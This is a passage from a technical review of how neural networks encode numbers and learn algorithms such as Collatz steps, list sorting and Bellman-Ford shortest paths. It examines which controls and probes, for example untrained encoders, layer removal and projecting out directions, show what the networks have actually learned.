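In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) ran both kinds of control on another task. An encoder-decoder transformer reads the digits of a whole number $n$ and writes those of the next number in its Collatz sequence, which is $n/2$ if $n$ is even and $3n+1$ if it is odd. For numbers written in base 8, Gomezjurado Gonzalez fitted linear classifiers to the encoder's vectors to see what information they contained.

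| Classifier's input | Remainder of $n$ divided by 16 | First digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 100% | 61% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85% |
| Trained encoder | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so training adds nothing there. The first digit of the answer depends on several digits at once, and the trained encoder does better on it than the untrained one. Two-dimensional pictures show the same contrast. Gomezjurado Gonzalez drew them using the two directions that best separated the groups, which PCA does not do. Remainders after division by 8 form separate clusters even in the untrained encoder, while the answer's first digit separates only after training. Without the untrained encoder for comparison, the remainder clusters would have looked like evidence of learning.

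When a new decoder learned from 1,000 numbers, it reached 96% accuracy on unseen numbers with the frozen trained encoder and 27% with the frozen random one. With 50,000 numbers, both exceeded 99%, so learned features helped most when training numbers were scarce. If Yan and colleagues' network behaves similarly, random bit vectors might do well with 224 training numbers and badly with 64, so the control would be most informative at the bottom of their table.

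### One-hot, scalar and bit encodings

Other ways of feeding numbers to a network make different promises about an unseen number.

| Encoding | Embedding of an unseen number | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot, a separate vector per number | Random starting value | Training on other numbers does not place it |
| Scalar, one vector multiplied by the number | Exact position on the same line | Close numbers are hard to tell apart over a wide range |
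| Bits, one vector per bit | Sum of trained vectors | Each bit must have varied in training |

The most direct comparison is in *Learning Execution through Neural Code Fusion* (2019), by Shi, Swersky and colleagues, which predates Yan and colleagues' paper and shares several of its authors. It uses a program loop that repeats $k$ times. At each iteration, a small network takes $k$ and the current count as input and predicts whether the loop will continue. Training used $k$ = 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 37, and the test used every value from 1 to 80. With one-hot input, the network was right only for the values of $k$ in the training set. With scalar or bit input, it was also right for the values skipped between 1 and 37, and bit input kept working further beyond 37 than scalar input did.

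Scalar encodings lose precision when they have to cover a wide range of numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, using the example of xVal, which multiplies one learned vector by the number. Language models rescale their vectors to a standard length between layers, which would make 3 and 300 look nearly alike. To limit this, xVal scales every number to between −5 and 5. Neighboring whole numbers are then 0.04 apart if the range is 0 to 255, but only 0.00001 apart if it is 0 to a million.

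Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, with 30 million examples per task. They didn't withhold particular numbers, but with so many possible values, most test numbers were presumably new. The scalar encoding did poorly on every task, even with a logarithmic scale instead of a linear one. An encoding based on the 64 bits computers use to store decimal numbers was nearly perfect at comparison, addition, multiplication and division. A third encoding uses sines and cosines, which work like clock hands turning at different speeds. Adding two numbers then means adding the angles of their hands, and models with this encoding learned addition. Multiplication has no similar shortcut, and these models struggled with it.

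Binary isn't always the best number base. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained the Collatz transformer in six bases and measured how many different training numbers it needed to reach 90% accuracy on unseen numbers between 1 and 200,000.

| Base | Training numbers needed (two runs) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 417 and 402 |
| 12 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
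| 2 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Carries explain this. To compute $3n+1$, the network multiplies each digit by 3, adds the carry from the digit to its right and passes a new carry to the left. In base 6, a digit of 5 gives 15, 16 or 17 for incoming carries of 0, 1 and 2, and the outgoing carry is always 2. In base 8, the same totals give carries of 1, 2 and 2, so a change in the last digit can affect digits far to its left. Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases divisible by 3 would be easier, then repeated the test with $5n+1$. This time the network needed fewer than 500 numbers in base 10 but around 10,000 in base 6. How well a network handles unseen numbers therefore depends both on whether the encoding can represent them and on how well the encoding suits the operation.

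The format of the answer also affects performance. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) compares transformers that add three-digit numbers using either one symbol per number or one per digit. The paper varies the input and output formats separately and traces the difference in performance mainly to the output. Yan and colleagues' network writes its answers in binary, so even an answer it has never produced is a combination of eight bits it was trained to predict. This may account for some of its success on withheld numbers, but a plot of the input embeddings wouldn't show that effect.

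*Convergent Evolution* (2026) also finds that how numbers are divided up has a large effect, this time on the embeddings. In six-digit addition, transformers that split each number into three-digit chunks learned embeddings that reflected divisibility by 2, 5 and 10, but those that used a single symbol for most numbers did not. The latter have up to a million separate vectors to learn, so each one gets very little training.

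A model with a separate vector for each symbol can still handle a symbol missing from its training problems if the symbol appears elsewhere in training. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, trained language models the size of GPT-2 on sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. They withheld one digit at a time from the problems, but let it appear as the last digit of two-digit answers. When they withheld 0, the models failed on problems that contained it. Accuracy was highest for digits in the middle of the range and fell towards 0 and 9. Seeing the digit in answers probably helped, because GPT-2's standard design uses the same vector for a symbol in the input and in the output.

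Zeng and colleagues suggest that the middle digits do better because they have more neighbours to interpolate between. The embeddings of 4 and 5 did point in similar directions to more of the other digits' embeddings than those of 0 and 9 did. But other explanations are possible, since 1 is also the usual first digit of two-digit answers and 9 is the last digit before a carry. The result is still closer to real interpolation than Yan and colleagues' result, because no formula relates the vector for 5 to those for 4 and 6.

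### A new bit position

Yan and colleagues chose their withheld numbers at random from 0 to 255, so each of the eight bits took both values in training, and they never tested a new bit position. If they had trained the network on the numbers from 0 to 127 and tested it on those from 128 to 255, the bit worth 128 would have been 0 throughout training. Since the formula multiplies $v_7$ by that bit, no training example would have adjusted $v_7$, and it would have kept its random starting direction. The embedding of 200 would have been that of 72 plus a random shift that the later layers had never learned to interpret.

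The same condition applies to the loop experiment in *Learning Execution through Neural Code Fusion*. Numbers represented as bits generalize further there than numbers represented as scalars, provided that training has included both values of each bit. Training on values up to 37 meets this condition for numbers up to 63, because a new bit isn't needed until 64.

Abbe and colleagues studied the general case, in which a bit never changes in training. Infinitely many functions then fit the data equally well and differ only in their outputs when that bit flips. Suppose the true rule is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$ and $x_1$ is always +1 in training. A network biased towards low-degree polynomials will learn $x_2 + x_3x_4$, which fits all the training data but ignores $x_1$. A network that ignored the highest bit of 8-bit numbers in this way would treat 200 as 72.

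A network can succeed on inputs unlike those in its training data. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes a transformer trained to decide whether 20 bits are all 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. When tested with a 0 among those five, the transformer was still 100% accurate. The rule treats all positions alike, and a transformer that reads bits one at a time can use the same vector for a 0 wherever it occurs. By contrast, Yan and colleagues' formula gives each position its own vector, so nothing the network learns about the bit worth 64 carries over to the vector for the bit worth 128.

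## How do transformers sort, and which ones cope with longer lists?

Yan and colleagues' network relied on an outer program and a mask to track its progress, but a transformer that sorts on its own has neither. It reads the unsorted list and a separator, then writes the sorted list one number at a time, with each number added to its input for the next step. Given 15, 10, 12 and a separator, it has to write 10, then 12, then 15.

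If all the numbers are different, the transformer can sort them without a mask. At each step, it finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote, and it stops when no larger number is left. After writing 10, for example, it looks for the smallest number larger than 10. One attention layer is enough for this, because attention compares the current number with every number in the list at once.

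### Order in the attention matrices

The transformers in this section use one-hot input, with a separate vector for each number, so any order has to come from training.

Let $W_E$ be the table of embeddings, with one row per number, and let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values. A fourth matrix, $W_O$, brings the head's result back to the size of an embedding, and $W_U$ turns a vector into one score for each possible output. Multiplying these matrices together gives two square tables with a row and a column for every number:

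$$W_{QK} = W_E W_Q W_K^{\top} W_E^{\top}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

The first is the query-key matrix. Its entry in row 10, column 12 is the attention score that 12 receives when the current number is 10. The second is the output-value matrix. Its entry in row 12, column 12 measures how much attention to 12 raises the output score for 12. (Both formulas leave out the rescaling of vectors between layers.)

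*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes the two matrices in a network that sorts. Each row of the query-key matrix is low up to the current number, jumps just after it, and then declines, so the high scores form a band just above the diagonal when the numbers are in order. The output-value matrix has large positive entries on its diagonal, so the head copies whatever number it attends to.

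Here is a made-up query-key matrix for the list 15, 10, 12. Each number larger than the current one gets a score of 10 minus the difference between them, and everything else gets 0.

| Current number | Score of 10 | Score of 12 | Score of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the network has just written 10. The softmax gives 12 a weight of 0.95, 15 a weight of 0.05, and the rest almost nothing. If the output-value matrix has 10s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the output scores are about 9.5 for 12 and 0.5 for 15. With 52 possible outputs, 12 has a probability of over 99%. Once the network has written 12, the only larger number in the list is 15, which gets nearly all the attention.

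A PCA plot of the embeddings shows only $W_E$, so it can hide or exaggerate this order. If every embedding were stretched tenfold along one direction and the matching rows of $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ were divided by ten, both matrices would stay the same, but the PCA plot could look completely different.

### Two heads and lists of ten

Urdshals and Urdshals trained a transformer to sort lists of ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50. Its only computing layer was an attention layer with two heads. They tracked both matrices during training, along with an estimate of how complex the network's solution was. The estimate treats a solution as simpler if its weights can move further before the error rises.

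In the first hundred or so training steps, the error fell steeply and diagonals began to form in the output-value matrices. For a while, both heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Then they split the range between them, with one head copying the numbers in some stretches and the other copying the rest. The error and the estimated complexity both fell a little further. The split also appeared without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, although the patterns were noisier.

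In a network trained on lists whose numbers were closer together, one head's share of the range shrank until the other head did all the copying. The first head then developed a negative diagonal, meaning it lowered the output score of whatever number it attended to. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression, after a similar mechanism in the language model GPT-2. Removing the suppressing head didn't affect accuracy, but it made the network slightly less confident in its correct answers. In GPT-2, by contrast, copy-suppression seems to reduce overconfidence.

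The gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list explain much of this. In the made-up matrix, 12 scores three points higher than 15 but would score only one point higher than 13, so lists of close numbers need scores that fall more steeply. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the slope multiplied by the mean gap stayed nearly constant across training sets with mean gaps from about 2 to about 18. They suggest that dividing the range helps because each head can have a steep slope over a short stretch.

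The spread of the gaps mattered too. In a series of training sets with a mean gap of around 5, the heads' roles changed as the range of allowed gaps widened. With gaps from 2 to at most 11, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other was almost inactive. With an upper limit between 12 and 19, the second head suppressed copies, and from 21 upwards the two heads divided the range between them. Two training sets with the same variance but different mean gaps also led to different arrangements, so spread isn't the only factor.

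Urdshals and Urdshals tested networks on lists with different gaps between numbers, but not on lists longer than those used in training. The network with copy-suppression had a much higher error on widely spaced numbers than on the closely spaced ones it had trained on. Longer lists drawn from the same range also have different gaps, so a change in length can cause the same kind of failure.

### Why attention spreads out

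Longer lists also make it harder for attention to pick out one number. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this is unavoidable if lists can grow without limit. Suppose every attention score lies between $m$ and $M$. The largest possible numerator in the softmax is $e^M$, and the sum in the denominator is at least $n e^m$ for a list of $n$ items. No item can therefore have a weight above

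$$\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}$$

which shrinks towards zero as the list grows. The scores do have fixed limits if the network has a finite set of possible input items. Attention only averages vectors, so it can't push them outside a bounded region, and the layers in between are continuous functions, which keep a bounded region bounded.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread $M - m$ between the highest and lowest attention scores in the language model Gemma 2B as it read about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across its attention heads was 5.69. Attention is sharpest when one item has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. Even then, a spread of 5.69 would give the top item 95% of the attention in a list of 16, 23% in a list of 1,000 and under 2% in a list of 16,384.

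They also trained a network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6% on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the attention at test time raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%, partly because the largest item doesn't always have the highest attention score, and sharpening can then make the answer worse.

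The theorem doesn't rule out a transformer that sorts every list of different whole numbers between 1 and 256, because no such list has more than 256 entries. Later layers can also correct a blurred result. But training only on short lists doesn't push a network to learn the larger score differences that long lists require.

In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced the softmax with entmax, which gives low-scoring items a weight of exactly zero. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, their version gives weights of 0.83, 0.17 and 0, whereas the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 64 and counted a list as correct only if every number was in the right place.

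| Type of attention | 64 items | 128 items | 256 items | 512 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, scores scaled up with list length | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the 32 highest scores count | 100% | 92.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Entmax | 100% | 99.3% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Entmax with learned scaling | 100% | 100% | 79.7% | 0% |

Zero weights clearly help, but even the best version fails at eight times the training length. The measure is also strict, since a network that got 99% of the numbers right, with independent errors, would sort only 28% of 128-item lists perfectly.

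### Two kinds of perfect sorter

Softmax attention can do much better than this table suggests. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on lists of 16 different numbers, usually drawn from the range 1 to 256, and tested them on lists of every length up to the size of the range. Each layer had one attention head followed by a small network that processed each position separately. The transformers received no information about position. They were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

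Gatmiry and colleagues compared networks that all sorted lists of 16 items perfectly. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted every list, others sorted almost none, and hardly any fell in between. Removing the first attention layer broke every network. They call the networks that don't need the second layer single-stage and those that do two-stage. On longer lists, the two-stage networks remained almost perfectly accurate, while the single-stage ones failed.

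So perfect accuracy at the training length does not show which algorithm a network has learned, even when the architecture and training data are identical. Training error doesn't show it either, since both kinds of sorter reached nearly zero. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps around like a clock, can also learn different algorithms. Gatmiry and colleagues told the two kinds of sorter apart by removing a layer, which directly tests whether the network uses it. They didn't test whether a PCA plot could also distinguish them.

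### Longer lists are more crowded

A list of $K$ different numbers between 1 and $N$ has a mean gap of $(N+1)/(K+1)$ between neighbours in sorted order. The chance that the next number is exactly one higher is $K/N$. With numbers up to 256, the gaps shrink quickly:

| List length | Mean gap | Chance of a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% |

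In training, a list of 16 contains about one gap of 1 on average, but runs of close numbers are much rarer. The chance that a number's next two neighbours are one and two higher is about 0.4% in a list of 16 and 25% in a list of 128.

Single-stage networks couldn't sort 16 consecutive numbers in shuffled order, although two-stage networks could. The list was no longer than those in training, so this test separates the effect of close numbers from the effect of length. Yan and colleagues had found that close numbers were hard to sort and that attention lost sharpness on long lists. Gatmiry and colleagues connect the two findings, because close numbers become common as lists grow.

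Gatmiry and colleagues also varied the training length. When trained on lists of 64 numbers, single-stage networks sorted consecutive numbers perfectly, but networks trained on longer lists failed at smaller gaps between numbers. None of the two-stage networks trained on lists of only four numbers sorted the longest lists perfectly, whereas all those trained on lists of 16 or more sorted them almost without error.

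The longest lists contain 256 different numbers between 1 and 256, so the correct output is always 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 256. A network could produce this by counting, without using the list. Success on lists of intermediate length is better evidence that a network can sort, because it has to skip the numbers that aren't in the list.

### What the second layer adds

In two-stage networks, the layers handle different gaps between the current number and the next one in the sorted list. Without the second attention layer, most of these networks could no longer sort complete lists, but they still chose the right number whenever it was exactly one higher than the current number. They needed the second layer for larger gaps.

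Gatmiry and colleagues checked this by forcing one layer's attention onto a number they chose and seeing whether the network then wrote that number. Redirecting the first layer, while keeping what it passed to the second attention layer unchanged, often worked at the smallest gaps but almost never at gaps of 20. Redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output at the larger gaps. At a gap of 1, both interventions, applied separately, worked on the same input about 20% of the time, though this varied widely between networks.

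At medium gaps, the two layers appear to work together. On typical lists, the first layer attends most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second does so about 99.5% of the time. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the number the first layer attends to most gives the second layer an upper limit for its search. If the current number is 250 and the first layer attends most to 270, the second layer can concentrate on numbers from 250 to 270 instead of ranking the whole range.

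To test this, they fixed the current number at 250 and forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers. The second layer's attention usually peaked somewhere between 250 and the chosen number. The peak moved up as the chosen number increased, but levelled off at about 300. This pattern didn't hold when the chosen number was very close to 250, so the mechanism probably doesn't explain how two-stage networks cope with the most crowded lists. The first layer's ability to handle small gaps is a more likely explanation.

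Single-stage networks also spread their attention more widely than two-stage networks. Gatmiry and colleagues counted the keys (input items) that received more than 4% of the attention. In the first layer, single-stage networks had about 3.6 such keys at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length, while two-stage networks had about 1.5 and 3.1. In the second layer of two-stage networks, the count rose from about 1.5 at the training length to about 6 at sixteen times that length. Attention therefore spreads out in both kinds as lists get longer, as the softmax calculation would suggest, but two-stage networks leave fewer keys for the later layers to separate.

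### Steering training towards one kind

The starting weights largely determine which kind emerges. When the numbers went up to 128 and the starting weights had the same typical size in both layers, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. Gatmiry and colleagues then changed the standard deviation of the starting weights in one layer at a time.

| First layer | Second layer | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
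| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A plausible explanation is that the layer with larger starting weights receives larger updates early on. If the first layer learns to sort before the second has developed, training puts no pressure on the second to contribute. Two-stage networks were also more common on harder tasks. Nearly all networks were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. With numbers up to 256, all of the networks with 32-dimensional embeddings were two-stage, compared with none of those with 80-dimensional embeddings.

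An extra training task can also help transformers sort longer lists. In *Improving Length-Generalization in Transformers via Task Hinting*, Awasthi and Gupta (2023) trained a two-layer transformer both to sort and to find a number's successor in the list. With some repeated numbers in the training data, it reached 92.6% accuracy on lists of 100, while the same network without the extra task stayed close to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that Awasthi and Gupta's network resembles their own two-stage ones, since its second attention layer also seems to find the next number, which the final layer then cleans up.

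### When one layer is enough

A second layer isn't always necessary for sorting longer lists. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, single-stage networks sorted longer lists, and so did networks with only one layer, so the failure they found is specific to networks that rely on a single attention head. Among four-layer networks with one head per layer, the only ones that failed on longer lists were those that used just the first attention layer.

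Even a single head can cope with longer lists if it is trained differently. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained ten one-layer, one-head transformers on lists of up to 50 different numbers, drawn from 150 possible values. All ten were more than 90% accurate on lists of 101 to 150 numbers. They may have done better than Gatmiry and colleagues' single-head networks because the numbers in their training lists were closer together. When 50 numbers are drawn from 150 and sorted, a third of the gaps between neighbours are 1, compared with a sixteenth in Gatmiry and colleagues' training lists. Huang and colleagues also varied the length of their training lists, so their networks were trained on a wide range of gaps. But the two experiments differ in other ways, including how they handle position, and nobody has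 tested which difference matters.

Huang and colleagues translated their networks into short programs, then removed every part that the output didn't depend on. They accepted a program only if it matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. In the sorting program, one matrix gives more weight to numbers slightly larger than the current one, as in Urdshals and Urdshals' network. The next step keeps only the number with the largest share of the attention. When no larger number remains, the attention spreads over many items, and the program relies on that spread, which the same step turns into an end marker.

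### Finding the minimum reverses the pattern

Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer design to find the smallest of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time allowing repeats. Training again produced single-stage and two-stage networks, but now the single-stage ones did better on longer lists. A third task was to repeatedly subtract the largest coin that fits into the remaining sum. Networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better on this task, though the split was less clear than in sorting.

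The two kinds of minimum-finder make different mistakes. Two-stage networks have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks cope better with such lists but worse with repeated numbers. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and appears once, while the next smallest number has a score of $a_2$ and appears $n$ times. The minimum gets more attention than all those copies together only if

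$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad a_1 - a_2 > \ln n$$

The minimum needs a lead of 2.8 points with 16 copies and 6.9 points with 1,000. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the second layer helps create such a lead, but they haven't traced the mechanism in minimum-finding as they did in sorting.

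## What do the hidden states do while a network finds shortest paths?

A shortest-path network usually applies a single processor repeatedly, so researchers follow its computation from step to step rather than comparing layers, as Gatmiry and colleagues could with their two-layer sorting transformers. Mirjanić and colleagues traced these steps for Bellman-Ford. In their projections, runs on different graphs follow similar curves and slow down towards the end. They also tested whether the network's answers depend on the directions that stand out in the projections.

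### The network and its recordings

Mirjanić and colleagues started from the pointer graph network, an established message-passing design. They removed its ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, leaving the maximum over incoming messages as the only nonlinear operation. The simplified network, LinearPGN, can still represent Bellman-Ford exactly by using its maximum in place of the algorithm's minimum, but in practice it reached about 94% accuracy. Triplet-GMPNN, a stronger network whose messages combine information from three nodes at a time, exceeded 97%, and projections of its hidden states looked similar.

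The recordings form an array with four axes: graphs, nodes, the 128 numbers in a hidden state, and steps. Mirjanić and colleagues kept only graphs on which the algorithm stops after the same number of steps. Without this filter, the later steps would have data only from graphs with long runs. Because of the filter, a single plot can't show how short runs differ from long ones.

PCA needs a table with two axes, so they first pooled the nodes in the way described earlier:

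$$p_k^{(t)} = \max_v h_{v,k}^{(t)}$$

Here $h_{v,k}^{(t)}$ is the $k$-th number in the hidden state of node $v$ at step $t$. If a graph had only two towns, with states (1, 6) and (4, 2), the pooled vector would be (4, 6), which is neither town's state. Swapping the two states would swap the towns' answers but leave the pooled vector unchanged. A plot of pooled vectors can therefore show how a run proceeds, but not which road the network chose for each town.

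From the pooled vectors, Mirjanić and colleagues drew both kinds of plot, with one point per run or one point per step.

### What the percentages depend on

On random graphs, three principal components captured these shares of the variance:

| Plot | Pooling over nodes | Share in three components |
|---|---|---|
| One point per run | largest value | 63.5% |
| One point per run | average | 94% |
| One point per step | largest value | 96.4% |

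Mirjanić and colleagues compare both kinds of plot with the 2.3% baseline for an even spread, but that baseline is correct only for the per-step plot. In the per-run plot, each point has 128 numbers for every step, so with ten steps an even spread would put 0.23% in three directions. With only 100 runs, the figure would be about 3%, because 100 points can vary in at most 99 directions. The reported 63.5% is well above all of these figures.

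An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because the encoder builds its 128-number vectors from a few numbers per town and one length per road. The vectors therefore occupy only a few dimensions before the processor runs. An untrained network would be a more demanding comparison, as it was for the Collatz transformer.

The 96.4% also includes the movement that all runs share. Mirjanić and colleagues note that states differ much more between steps than between graphs. Subtracting the average state at each step before applying PCA would show how much order remains in the differences between graphs.

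The shares also depend on how the node states are pooled. Taking the smallest value instead of the largest gave nearly identical shares, but taking the average raised the per-run figure from 63% to 94%. A hypothetical case shows how averaging can do this. Suppose half of the variance in the nodes' states is common to the whole graph and lies in three directions, while the other half is specific to each node and spreads over many directions. Averaging over 16 independent nodes leaves the common half alone and divides the node-specific half by 16. The three directions then hold 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/16), or 94%, of the variance instead of 50%, even though the network is the same.

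Mirjanić and colleagues consider the choice of pooling harmless because the plots look alike. That is reasonable for the shapes, but the percentage depends on the pooling as well as the network.

### Scaling every road

To find out what the positions in these plots mean, Mirjanić and colleagues changed the input graphs in ways that don't affect the algorithm's choices. The simplest is to multiply every road length by the same positive number $\lambda$. This multiplies every distance by $\lambda$, so whichever route was shorter stays shorter. Adding a constant to every road length can change which route is shorter, because a route of three roads would grow by more than a route of one.

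Researchers scaled the road lengths in one random graph by values of $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. Larger values could have produced roads longer than any in training, and very small ones would have brought the lengths close to 0, which the network treats as "no road". At each step, the pooled states formed a one-dimensional curve.

Any network whose states vary continuously with its inputs would produce a curve here, trained or not, because only one number changes from graph to graph. The curve's shape is more informative. If the hidden states stored distances along fixed directions, they would move in proportion to $\lambda$ and trace a straight line, but Mirjanić and colleagues found a bent one. Taking a maximum can cause a bend if scaling changes which message is largest. Scaling never changes which route is shortest in Bellman-Ford, so the bend probably means that some of the network's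 comparisons depend on the overall size of the lengths, although it could also come from the pooling or from coordinates that don't affect the answer.

### Reweighting without changing the choices

The other change comes from Johnson's algorithm, which uses it to get rid of negative road lengths. Give every town $u$ an arbitrary number $h(u)$, and replace the length of each road from $u$ to $v$ by

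$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v)$$

Take three towns and three one-way roads, with $h(S) = 0.20$, $h(A) = 0.10$ and $h(B) = 0.05$:

| | Original | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Road from S to A | 0.70 | 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Road from S to B | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.45 |
| Road from B to A | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
| A after round 1 | 0.70, from S | 0.80, from S |
| Route to A through B | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |
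| A after round 2 | 0.60, from B | 0.70, from B |

Two roads became longer and one became shorter, yet in both graphs the algorithm first reaches A directly and then switches to the route through B. The advantage of that route is 0.10 both times. On the way through B, the reweighting adds $h(S) - h(B)$ and then $h(B) - h(A)$, and the two terms with $h(B)$ cancel. Every route from S to A therefore changes by the same amount, $h(S) - h(A)$, however many towns it passes through. In general, the new distance to a town $u$ is

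$$\hat{d}(u) = d(u) + h(S) - h(u)$$

and this holds after every round, so each town points to the same neighbour throughout the run.

Mirjanić and colleagues drew the original lengths from the range 1/4 to 3/4 and the values of $h$ from 0 to 1/4, which keeps all the new lengths between 0 and 1. They also report the same results with a setting of 1/2 instead of 1/4, but this is presumably a misprint, because it would force every original length to be 1/2. They made eight random graphs and many reweighted versions of each. In the per-step plot, the eight groups formed clearly separate clusters, and Mirjanić and colleagues conclude that the network learns to place graphs with the same execution close together.

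The clusters are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the inputs already form groups. All versions of a graph share the same roads, which differ from those of other random graphs. Even the lengths are similar within a group. If both random draws are uniform, the original lengths have a variance of 1/48 and the reweighting adds 1/96, so two thirds of the variance in length lies between groups. A network that had learned nothing about shortest paths might therefore still keep the groups apart. A useful control would change the lengths at random by similar amounts, so that the algorithm's choices change. If those graphs formed equally tight clusters, the clusters would reflect similar inputs rather than similar runs of the algorithm.

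Reweighting may also produce graphs unlike those the network trained on. An example graph in the paper is undirected, so each edge has the same length both ways. Reweighting adds $h(u) - h(v)$ in one direction and subtracts it in the other. If the network trained only on undirected graphs, then the runs on reweighted graphs, which still looked orderly, would be evidence that it can handle unfamiliar inputs.

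### One main direction per cluster

A graph of 16 towns can be reweighted in 15 independent ways, since adding the same amount to every $h$ changes nothing. Yet each cluster stretches mainly in one direction, most visibly in the per-run plot, and its length in that direction is greater than the distance between neighboring clusters.

The formula for the new distances may explain this. Raising the start's number, $h(S)$, by 0.1 lengthens the distance to each of the 15 other towns by 0.1, whereas raising another town's number shortens only the distance to that town. After pooling, $h(S)$ should therefore have by far the largest effect. If so, a cluster's main direction mostly shows whether all the distances are long or short. Colouring the points by $h(S)$ would test this guess.

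Mirjanić and colleagues wanted to know whether movement along these directions affects the network's answers. Since all graphs in a cluster call for the same choices, the network might ignore differences within a cluster altogether. They collected hundreds of clusters and computed each one's main direction at each step, because the directions turn gradually across the latent space. While the network ran on test graphs, they found the cluster closest to its current state and altered the state along that cluster's direction. For a state $x$ and a direction $u$ of length 1, the two projections are

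$$x_{\text{out}} = x - (u \cdot x)\,u, \qquad x_{\text{onto}} = (u \cdot x)\,u$$

Projecting out a direction removes it and keeps everything else, while projecting onto it keeps only that direction. A control repeated the experiment with the average of all the clusters' directions.

| Change to the hidden states | Closest cluster's direction | Average direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.58% | 93.58% |
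| Noise in a random direction | 93.17% | 93.17% |
| Noise along the direction | 88.55% | 90.60% |
| Projecting out | 63.46% | 5.20% |
| Projecting onto | 71.74% | 26.07% |

These directions clearly affect the network's performance. Removing the closest cluster's direction lowered performance by 30 percentage points, and keeping only that direction did less damage than removing it. Mirjanić and colleagues conclude that moving a state along this direction changes what the state represents. They suggest that the latent space may consist of small patches, where moving within a patch is harmless but moving farther leads to a patch with a different execution.

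A single number per town preserves 72% accuracy. Bellman-Ford itself stores only one distance per town and uses the road lengths again at every step, so the result fits the guess that the main direction tracks distance.

The noise results are less conclusive. Noise along the closest cluster's direction lowered accuracy by five points, but the reported spread of that result is 6.28 points. Random noise is also a weak baseline. In 128 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 1/128 of its squared length along any given direction, so nearly all of the noise is in directions where the states hardly vary. Adding noise along another high-variance direction would show whether the network is especially sensitive to the cluster directions or is sensitive to any direction in which its states vary widely.

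The control raises the same doubt, because removing the average direction destroyed almost all of the network's accuracy. What the clusters share therefore mattered more than what is specific to the closest one. The average is also hard to interpret because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction. The vectors $u$ and $-u$ describe the same line but average to zero unless the experimenter aligns their signs first.

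At least some of the directions visible in the plots therefore affect this network's answers. The experiment doesn't show which calculation uses them. Finding that out requires tracing individual weights, as He and colleagues did in another shortest-path network.

### Does a run settle at an end state?

In the per-step plot, the first few steps are long, and from the fifth step onwards the points blend into one another. The distance the states travel per step quickly falls towards zero. Mirjanić and colleagues describe this as convergence to an attractor. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a set of states that the update maps to itself and that draws in nearby states. It can be a single point, a loop or something more complicated.

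The runs don't all end at the same point, even when their graphs differ only in edge weights. Mirjanić and colleagues call this a partial attractor. In plots that spread the steps out from left to right, the paths become nearly parallel towards the end, whereas they would converge if the runs shared an endpoint.

The network would fail if every node in every graph ended in the same hidden state, because the decoder would then give the same answer for every node. In the worked example, the decoder has to compute the final distance to A from A's hidden state, and that distance is 0.60 in one graph and 0.70 in the other.

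It makes more sense to look for a separate end state for each graph. Georgiev, Liò and Buffelli (2024), in *The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner*, write this condition as

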